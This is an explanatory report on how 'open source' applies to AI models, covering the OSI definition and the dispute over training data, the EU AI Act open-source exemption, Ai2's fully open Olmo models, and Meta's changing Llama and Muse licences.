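Many journalists call models like DeepSeek's R1 open source, although DeepSeek withheld the training data and the complete training code. Whether the label fits depends on whose definition one uses. The answer also matters legally because the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its duties.

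### Why AI has no single source code

The rule for ordinary software is fairly clear. The Open Source Definition, in use since the late 1990s, requires a developer to publish the source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. People can study, change and rebuild a web browser, for example, using the same source code.

The preferred form of a language model depends on the task. A law firm that wants R1 to draft better contracts needs the weights, which it can fine-tune cheaply. A researcher who wants to know whether R1 solved a test problem or memorized the answer needs the training data. Someone who wants a similar model trained without copyrighted books needs the data, the training code and several million dollars.

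A programmer with about 25 years in Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, made a similar point on the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum. Retraining even a model with 7 billion weights was far beyond this programmer's budget, so the programmer considered the weights the form to modify. Debian's members have argued since at least 2003 about what counts as source code for things like sound files and the software inside chips. They sometimes ask whether the original author has an advantage that everyone else lacks. R1 falls short by that standard because DeepSeek can change the data and retrain, while outsiders can only start from the finished weights.

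### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software and approves licences, released version 1.0 of a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The AI definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms practical, a developer must supply the code, the weights and what the definition calls "data information".

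The definition requires the complete code used to filter the data, train the model and run it, including the settings. This goes further than the rule for software, where a developer need not publish the compiler. The Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that compilers are standard tools but training code is not, so others cannot build their own version without it. EleutherAI's year of programming and the DAPO group's two-month search for details missing from R1's description both support this.

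The weights must come under terms that preserve the same four freedoms. The definition refers to "terms" because it is still unclear whether copyright covers model weights. A developer may require modified versions to carry the same terms but may not ban particular uses, even harmful ones. BLOOM failed to meet the definition because its terms ban some uses.

Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The Initiative sorts data into four classes:

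| Class of data | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | text under a licence that allows copying and resharing | share it |
| Public | web pages that anyone can read | list it and where to find it |
| Obtainable | an archive that sells access | list it and where to buy it |
| Unshareable | patients' medical records | describe it in detail |

A hospital could use the description of unshareable records to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The definition only requires developers to describe and list the data they used, however; the instruction to share open data appears in the Initiative's answers. A developer could apparently comply with the definition without releasing its own cleaned copy of data that it was free to publish.

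Good data information can be nearly as useful as the data. The Brown students matched GPT-2 on most tests after reading a short account of how OpenAI had chosen its web pages. Data information helps less when the data are expensive to make, such as worked solutions written by specialists.

It is also hard to decide how much detail is enough. Volunteers tried the definition on at least a dozen models, and five passed, including Pythia, from EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative thought that Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, would probably pass if its developer changed the licence. But *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which the Initiative wrote about an earlier draft, had listed Falcon among the models that would fail under any licence, because its developer had not disclosed enough about the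 data. The final wording is, if anything, more demanding. One participant in the forum asked whether anyone could judge data information without rebuilding the system, which for V3 would cost over $5 million.

### The dispute over the data

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data, which caused more argument than any other part of it. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who directs developer policy at GitHub, gave the copyright reason in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. EU law lets developers copy works to train AI, although outside scientific research the owners can opt out. It does not let developers put those copies online, so publishing a collection of web pages can be illegal even if training on it was lawful.

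Using only old works doesn't solve the problem, because copyright expires at different times in different countries. Reda's example is the first version of Mickey Mouse, which is out of copyright in the United States but still protected in Germany. Anyone who publishes a dataset online has to comply with the law wherever people can download it. Reda argued that under a stricter definition, the EU's exceptions for AI training would help only proprietary models.

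The Initiative also gave practical examples. The Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. If open-source status depended on the data being available, Pythia could have lost that status without any change to the model. Some developers use federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate phones or hospital computers, so there is no single dataset to publish. A developer that publishes its sources is also easier for copyright owners to sue than a competitor that used the same texts secretly.

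Critics reply that a system is not open if the public cannot rebuild it. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends users' rights over software, argued this in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, writing that for a neural network "the training data is the source code". Karpathy similarly treats the dataset as most of the source in *Software 2.0*. The Initiative denies that training data is equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. Its volunteers judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model.

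The Initiative seems to be right that people can modify a model without its training data, since thousands have fine-tuned models whose data they have never seen. But the definition also includes the freedom to study a system, and on that point the critics have the better case. When a dataset has trillions of tokens, a good summary may well be more useful to a researcher than the raw text. But while a researcher can learn from a summary that the dataset contains medical forums, they can't learn whether it includes a particular exam question or a particular patient's address.

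A good reason to withhold medical data does not make an AI system open. According to FOSS Force (2025), the Free Software Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to keep patients' records private, and that using the resulting system may be ethically excusable, but it would still call that system nonfree. In slides for FOSDEM, a conference of free-software developers, the Foundation agreed that the non-software parts of AI have no equivalent of source code, but concluded that training data should be free so that users can retrain a model from scratch.

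Reda's argument is harder to answer, because it applies to ordinary web text and therefore to almost every large language model. Kühn reports that the Initiative did not want a definition that no existing system could meet, but Pythia and OLMo could have met a strict one, since their developers had published their data. The difficulty was that those datasets might not be legal everywhere.

Neither side has persuaded the whole movement. In 2025 a Debian developer proposed that models released without their original training data not count as free under the project's guidelines. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that the developer later withdrew the proposal. Kühn was not sure that public training data were the only acceptable answer. He expected it to take at least a decade to decide where to draw the line, and wanted the Initiative to publish recommendations until then.

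### One model under three tests

A pass-or-fail definition puts R1, which came with its weights and a long technical paper, in the same category as a model that nobody outside the company that made it can download. Two other schemes grade models by how open they are.

The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, has three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short documents describing the model and its data. The middle class, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. The highest, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that processed them and checkpoints saved during training. Every part needs an open licence. The highest class is therefore stricter about data than the Open Source AI Definition, and the lowest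 requires much less code.

The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index), which documented the gaps in V3's data, scores each part of a release separately. It covers the data and weights of both the base model and the finished one, the training code, several kinds of documentation, and the means of access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) trace the index to a comparison of chatbots that they launched in July 2023. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they used 14 dimensions of openness to expose "open-washing", in which a company advertises a model as open while withholding most of it.

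Applying the three tests to R1 gives different results:

| Test | Result for R1 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | fail | incomplete training code and too little data information |
| Model Openness Framework | lowest class at best | weights and a detailed paper, but no complete training code; a strict assessor would also want a separate document on the data |
| European Open Source AI Index | mixed | credit for weights, papers and API access; little or none for base data and training code |

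The scales differ even in how they score the licence. The European Open Source AI Index gives full marks only if the whole project, including the data and the training code, is under approved licences, so R1's MIT licence is not enough. A fourth scale, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*, gives its top licence score to any model whose weights are under MIT or Apache 2.0, and scores the data separately.

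For someone choosing a model, the separate marks are more useful than the overall verdict. A company that wants to fine-tune R1 and sell the result needs only the weights and the licence, and R1 does as well on those as a fully open model. But a scientist studying how training data affect reasoning would find R1 nearly useless compared with a fully open model.

### What the EU exempts

The AI Act's test for open source concerns the licence and the weights. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's working threshold for such a model is more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles in *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The hypothetical 7-billion-weight model at the start would take 2.1 × 10^23 operations to train, about twice the compute threshold.

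To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release such a model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the weights and information on the architecture and on how to use the model, but it need not publish training data or training code. In effect, the exemption covers open-weight models with permissive licences, so R1 appears to count as open source under the Act, although it fails the Open Source AI Definition.

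The exemption removes some duties and leaves others:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
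| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing for and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | only with systemic risk | no | yes |

The copyright policy must explain, among other things, how the developer respects copyright owners who have opted out of AI training. Lawmakers kept this duty for open models, along with the duty to publish a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data. The exemptions they did grant make more sense, since a company building on an open model can at least download and test it.

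The summary is much less detailed than data information. The Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks developers to name their main public datasets, say whether they used licensed, user-supplied or AI-generated data, and list the web domains that supplied the most text. The list covers the top 10% of domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies. Copyright owners can use the list to find out whether a developer probably copied their site, but it is less useful to someone trying to rebuild the model.

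### When an open model loses the exemption

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to threaten large-scale harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law still presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of an open model in this category has all the duties of a closed-model developer, plus the extra duties for systemic risk.

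The threshold is based on compute and doesn't account for training methods, so the weaker of two models can be classed as the more dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which did better on most of DeepSeek's tests, used about a third of the compute needed to reach it.

This problem will grow if methods keep improving. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a level of ability that takes 6 × 10^25 operations one year takes 10^25 the next, so a developer could reach it without exceeding the threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as methods improve. But a lower threshold would also cover older models that are less capable for the same compute, so the power to designate individual models may be more useful.

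The duties also don't fit open weights well. A developer can test a model before release and report incidents afterwards, but it can't recall the weights. Guarding weights against theft makes little sense once they are public.

### Which licences qualify

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" fairly strictly. A licence fails if it allows only research or other non-commercial use, as AlphaFold 3's terms do. It also fails if it forbids redistribution, or if companies above a certain number of users need separate permission, as under Meta's Llama licences. A developer may ask for credit and require people who share modified versions to use the same or similar terms.

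The guidelines also exclude a model if people must pay to download it, if it is free for universities but not for businesses, or if people can get it only by buying a support contract. The developer may still make money from the model, for example by selling hosting or support, as long as anyone can get and use the model without buying these services.

The Commission's guidelines leave room for proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, whereas the Open Source Initiative accepts no such limits. A model with restrictions like BLOOM's might therefore count as open source under the guidelines but not under the Initiative's definition. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

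### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission states in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

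The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

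The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. An unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes, none of which affects the open-source exemption, and notes that the duties for general-purpose models continue. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gives DeepSeek more time to publish a summary for the original V3 and R1, but not for models it released later.

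### How much developers disclose about their data

So far, developers release weights far more readily than data, as Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, found when it launched its openness index in December 2025. No model it assessed got full marks. It cited OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a prominent example of releasing weights under a permissive licence while disclosing little else.

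The detailed scores show that developers who release a model's weights can disclose as little about its training data as those who keep them private. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the highest possible score for its licence and zero for disclosure of pre-training data. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, also scored zero on data, as did GPT-5 and Grok 4, whose weights are private.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers whole companies and includes closed models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the same developers did not necessarily become more secretive. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

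Both assessments predate the AI Office's enforcement powers. The required summaries should raise the lowest scores a little, but they won't give researchers a dataset to study or train on. The Open Source Initiative's September 2026 post *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* therefore points to OLMo, whose developers publish the data, code and weights together. OLMo also led Artificial Analysis' ranking.

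## Olmo: releasing the data, code and weights together

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes almost everything from the development of its Olmo language models, including the training data, the code, the final weights and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. People who download an open-weight model such as R1 can run and fine-tune it. With Olmo, they can also search the text it was trained on, or repeat part of its training with something changed.

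### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2 released its newest Olmo models, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. The five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, and Ai2 trained them all the same way so that researchers could compare them. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pre-training took 423 billion tokens for the smallest model and 5.07 trillion for the largest. Each model then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text and another 100 billion to help it handle long documents. Ai2 published the data, code, logs, test results and 1,707 checkpoints.

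Pre-training the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, or 192 chip-hours. Training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours.

Olmo 3, from November 2025, is a larger family, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the following parts:

| Part | What Ai2 published | What it adds to the weights |
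|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | the mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, the 9 trillion it came from, and a sample of 150 billion | outsiders can search the text, or change the mix and retrain |
| Data for later stages of base training | mixes of 50 to 100 billion tokens, chosen from pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion | outsiders can test how late additions affect the model |
| Post-training data | worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning | outsiders can repeat or alter the steps that produced the reasoning model |
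| Code | programs for cleaning data, removing duplicates, training and testing | a new team needn't write its own |
| Checkpoints | saved weights from every stage | researchers can find out when an ability appeared, or restart from that point |
| Logs | measurements recorded during training | a team can check whether its own run is going as it should |

Every part of Olmo 3 has a permissive licence, according to InfoQ (2025). noze's *OLMo* records that Ai2 released the first OLMo in 2024 with the weights and code under Apache 2.0 and the dataset under ODC-BY, a database licence that requires attribution. The weights of a later Ai2 model, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, are also under Apache 2.0. A database licence covers the collection as a whole, but the people who wrote the web pages in it keep whatever rights they had.

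Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model at $2.75 million. They used a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days and assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

At the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reported for October 2026, the same run would cost about $3.8 million. The figure includes time lost to crashes and repeated attempts at post-training, but not salaries or the experiments on smaller models that produced the method. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1, which adds about $226,000 at $2 an hour.

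### What outsiders can do with the extra parts

Marcus's *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* gives the example of a developer who thinks a model would be safer if it had never learned from Reddit. The developer can't test this by fine-tuning, because the Reddit text has already shaped the weights. With Olmo, the developer can remove the text and train again, but retraining the 32-billion-weight model would cost millions of dollars. A university could afford to retrain the smallest Olmicro.

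Results from such a small model may not carry over to a large one. Ai2 found that a trend line fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the average test score of the largest to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but the largest Olmicro has only ten times as many weights as the smallest, and predicting an average score is easier than predicting the effect of a particular change to the data.

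Checkpoints save other researchers the cost of retraining a model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, uses 42 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model to study how the model acquires language.

The data also help researchers tell whether a training method works. Reinforcement learning can appear to improve a model's reasoning when the model has already seen the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards raised scores as much as correct ones, apparently for this reason. So they checked their reinforcement learning problems against Olmo's earlier training data and removed any overlap. The DAPO group couldn't run that check on its Qwen model, because Alibaba hasn't published the training data.

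### Teaching a model invented facts

The Open Source Initiative cites an experiment on how Olmo memorises and forgets as an example of research that needed a full release. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, described it in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024).

The researchers used GPT-4 to write more than 100 passages about invented people, places and events, so the model could not have learned about them before. They took OLMo checkpoints from early, middle and late in training (after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-weight model) and continued training them on the original data with the passages added. They included some passages ten times in the same words, 100 training steps apart, others ten times in different words, and others only once.

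The researchers measured learning by removing the end of a sentence and recording the probability the model gave to the right ending. Each passage had 15 such sentences. Five came word for word from the passage, five reworded it and five required the model to combine facts from it.

The probability of the right ending rose after the model trained on a passage, then fell as it trained on other text. Some of the gain usually remained when the passage came round again, so repeated exposure built up knowledge. Forgetting was fairly regular. The share of the gain that remained, R, fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, t:

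R ≈ 1 − a × log₁₀(t)

If a were 0.25, for instance, half of the gain would remain after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000 and none after 10,000. Gains from a fact that appeared less than once every 10,000 steps would therefore never accumulate, however long training went on. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why language models are poor at obscure facts.

The models forgot passages faster when they were repeated word for word than when they were reworded, which supports the common practice of removing duplicates from training data. Later checkpoints were no better than earlier ones at learning and keeping new facts, but the 7-billion-weight model was better than a 1-billion-weight model.

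To study pre-training, the researchers needed the checkpoints, the code and the original data, so that the invented passages were the only thing they changed. With the final weights alone, they could have studied how a model forgets the same passages after being fine-tuned on them, but not how it forgets them during pre-training.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

OlmoTrace, which Ai2 launched in April 2025, searches the training data for phrases in a model's answer. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues explain the method in *OLMoTrace* (2025). The version for the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 covers about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and works as follows:

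1. The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 450 tokens would have at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole, and highlights the matching words.

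This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. The program is fast because Ai2 has already sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A search can then halve the remaining list at each step, like someone looking up a word in a dictionary. It takes at most 43 halvings to search 4.6 trillion positions.

Finding a phrase in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned it there. The model may have picked up the fact from hundreds of differently worded pages that the search doesn't find, or composed a common phrase itself. Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data", which is too strong if it means finding the causes of an answer. The tool is better at detecting copying, and a user can also check whether the text matching a surprising claim comes from a textbook or a joke.

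### Does publishing the data make a model worse?

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo with open-weight models whose developers withhold the training data. The table gives some of the scores for reasoning models with 32 billion weights.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
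| Following instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |

Olmo was better at mathematics and following instructions, but weaker on knowledge and science. It trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, so its weaker scores may be due to less training rather than to disclosure.

Ai2 used its main set of tests to guide the development of Olmo's base model, so those tests may have favoured Olmo. On four tests that Ai2 ran only after release, Qwen 2.5's base model of the same size beat Olmo's by 3.5 to 18.5 points. But Qwen's training data might contain some of the test questions, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

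Fully open models also differ greatly from one another. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took nearly six times as much computation as training Olmo 3 32B. Yet its base model averaged 39.7 on the mathematics tests, compared with 61.9 for Olmo and 64.7 for Qwen 2.5. K2-V2, a fully open model from the LLM360 project that also has 70 billion weights, scored 72.9, higher than any of the open-weight models in the comparison, so publishing the data doesn't prevent a good score.

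Disclosure could still lead to a worse model, because a developer that intends to publish its data may have to leave out useful books, licensed articles or customers' conversations. To measure the effect, someone would have to train two models with the same methods and compute, one on everything available and one only on text that the developer could publish.

These scores are also a year old, and developers have since released much larger open-weight models. Olmicro is competitive for its size. Its largest model averaged 56.5 on Ai2's tests, against 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. But oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) points out that Olmicro trails newer models such as Qwen3.5 on long inputs and falls short of some models specialized for mathematics and code.

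### Research, chip sales and public service

Ai2 releases everything because its purpose is research. It has no shareholders, and it counts other people's discoveries as a benefit of its work. For example, outsiders have used Olmo to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to be nearly as open. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, explain that Nvidia benefits when more people build and use open models, because they need its chips. A competitor who copies Nvidia's Nemotron may therefore become a customer. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, far more than any Olmo 3 model, and Brand and Lambert report that the vast majority of the data is public. Nvidia also replaced its custom licence with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. But it keeps some of the data private, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language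 Models*, uses Nemotron as the main example of a model between open-weight and open-source.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus as a public service. They designed it to support more than 1,000 languages and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. These choices probably lowered its scores on English-language tests, but they make sense for a public institution that has to justify its data to citizens. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that public bodies should also pay to run such models, since weights are of little use to people without the hardware. A non-profit service that pools donated computing power already offers free access to Apertus.

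### Why few developers publish their data

Copyright is probably the most common obstacle to releasing training data, since republishing web pages can be illegal even where training on them is lawful. Marcus suspects that large companies release only weights partly because their data would show how much copyrighted text they had used. Tan and colleagues say that unclear copyright and licences make it risky for open developers to reuse one another's datasets.

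Privacy is a separate problem, because a text can be free of copyright restrictions and still contain someone's address. A model memorises only some of its training text, but a published dataset exposes all of it to anyone who searches. The risk is even greater for companies that train on conversations with their users, and they can't take the data back once others have copied it.

Withholding data also protects a developer's competitive advantage. Karpathy cut *nanochat*'s training time by about a quarter by changing the dataset, and a competitor could speed up its own training in the same way by using a good published data mix. Post-training examples that a company has paid specialists to write are even more valuable. Tan and colleagues worry that companies with closed models already profit from datasets that volunteers built for everyone.

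Hosting costs are a less convincing reason for a large company to withhold training data. At about 4 bytes per token, Olmo 3's pool of 9 trillion pre-training tokens takes up about 36 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping the data online costs about $720 a month, plus download charges. That is very little compared with a $2.75 million training run, though it may matter to volunteers. Image and video collections are much larger, so they cost more to host.

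Most users don't reward developers for overcoming these obstacles. Tan and colleagues counted about 6 million monthly downloads of Llama 3.1 8B in January 2026, but only 170,000 of Olmo 3 7B. Llama had been available for longer and came from a famous company, so the gap reflects more than demand for training data. But people who only run or fine-tune a model don't need its training data.

### Who pays for Olmo, and what changed in 2026

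Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and his company and later his estate paid for it. Its largest funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had planned. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science, according to Ai2 (2025). Nvidia therefore helps pay for Olmo's successors as well as its own Nemotron.

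Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 and soon joined Microsoft. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the Fund was replacing Ai2's general annual budget with grants for specific proposals. They expected the Fund to favour practical applications over building open models. The Fund said Ai2's work and mission would stay the same. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

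GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Six of them are among the 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 report. Their code and data are still public, so Microsoft gained their experience but not exclusive use of what they had built.

Ai2 has continued the programme, releasing new training software in October 2026. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the software as part of the next generation of Olmo and says it can train models with around a trillion weights. Ai2 is also taking on more applied work. In November, Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open-source tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

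It is less certain whether Ai2 can afford to train a trillion-weight model. Its five-year award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia comes to about $30 million a year, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

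## From Llama to Muse Glimmer: how Meta licensed its weights

Ai2 lets anyone use nearly everything it makes. Meta has published some of the world's most widely used weights, but it has kept changing who may use them and for what. At first it allowed only researchers to use them, then most companies as well. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of a new model, and four months later it released those of a smaller one to everyone. Its record since 2023 also gives some evidence of how far a developer can enforce such terms once people have the weights.

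### The 2023 leak

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code for running the models under the GPL, an open-source licence, but sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a copy of the weights.

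During that week outsiders could do almost nothing with the code, but they moved quickly once they had the weights. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs Llama on an ordinary laptop. That same month, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest Llama model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

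Companies that wanted a similar model they could lawfully sell had to wait for someone to reproduce Llama. Meta's paper described the training data well enough for the company Together and its partners to assemble a similar collection, RedPajama. Two researchers at Berkeley used RedPajama to train OpenLLaMA, a 7-billion-weight model, and released it under Apache 2.0 in June, less than four months after Meta's announcement.

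Meta disclosed less about its training data after that, even as it became more generous with its weights. The first paper had named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources, and authors cited this when they sued Meta in July 2023. The Llama 2 paper, published the same month, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources.

### What the Llama licences allowed

With Llama 2, Meta let most companies use its weights commercially for free. It then adjusted the conditions with almost every release.

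| Release | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, February 2023 | no | approved researchers only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | yes, up to 700 million monthly users | no use of outputs "to improve any other large language model" |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | same | as before, and products must display "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | same | outputs may train other models, but the names of those models must begin with "Llama" |
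| Llama 4, April 2025 | same | as before, but no rights for people or companies based in the EU |

Meta counted users towards the limit of 700 million only at the time it released each model, so a start-up that grew past the limit later kept its rights. In practice the clause applied to the few companies that were already that large, most of them Meta's competitors, and they had to ask Meta for a separate licence.

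In July 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta part of the revenue. A court filing made public in 2025 confirmed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with some of them.

The EU exclusion began in September 2024 with the versions of Llama 3.2 that could read images. It also covered both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, because they could read images too. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Europeans could still use products that someone outside the EU had built on the models.

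### Why an advertising company gave its models away

*Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024), published when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, gave Meta's reasons for releasing its weights. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so it lost little revenue by giving them away. Outside developers would write tools and improvements that Meta could also use. And Meta would not have to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone.

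The first reason is a version of an old business strategy, commoditising the complement, which the programmer Joel Spolsky described in a 2002 essay. Complements are products that people use together, such as cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, carmakers sell more cars. Meta earns its money from advertising, and AI models help it choose posts, target adverts and give people things to do in its apps. A good free model therefore limits what OpenAI or Google can charge for theirs without affecting Meta's income.

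This reasoning became harder to defend as models became more expensive. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly 70 times as many as the largest first-generation Llama model. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 hours, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. Meta could easily afford that. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts its advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter of 2026, or $62 million roughly every two hours. But the final training run soon became a small part of the total cost. Meta's capital spending rose from about $28 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2025, although part of that pays for its feeds and advertising systems.

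Meta needed a model for its own apps and would have paid to train one whether or not it released the weights, so the cost of training is not in itself a reason to withhold them. By releasing them, Meta gives up revenue it could have earned by selling access, and any help the weights give competitors is a further disadvantage. The potential revenue grew once businesses began paying large sums for coding agents and other AI services, and a company spending tens of billions of dollars has to show investors some revenue in return.

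The benefit was probably shrinking too. After R1, Chinese developers were giving away strong models, so OpenAI and Google faced free competition whatever Meta did.

Meta can also collect training data from a model it runs itself, but not from copies that people download and run on their own machines. It offers API customers a large discount if they let it train future models on their prompts and the answers they receive.

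### Closed in April, partly open by October

Llama 4 disappointed many developers, and Meta never released the largest version, which it had previewed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then, Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory.

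Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the laboratory's first model on 8 April 2026. People could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could use it through an API, but nobody could download it. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also did not disclose the number of weights, the architecture, the training data or the methods. Meta did say that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. If that is right, a competitor with enough chips might have gained more from the unpublished methods than from the weights.

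Four months later Meta partly changed its mind. It distilled Muse Spark into a model with 30 billion weights and released it on 10 August under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The licence has no limit on the number of users, no naming rule and no exclusion for Europeans. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called the licence a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old" and ran an 18-gigabyte compressed version of the model on a personal computer. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out that users still don't get everything that went into making the model, so Glimmer is open-weight rather than open-source.

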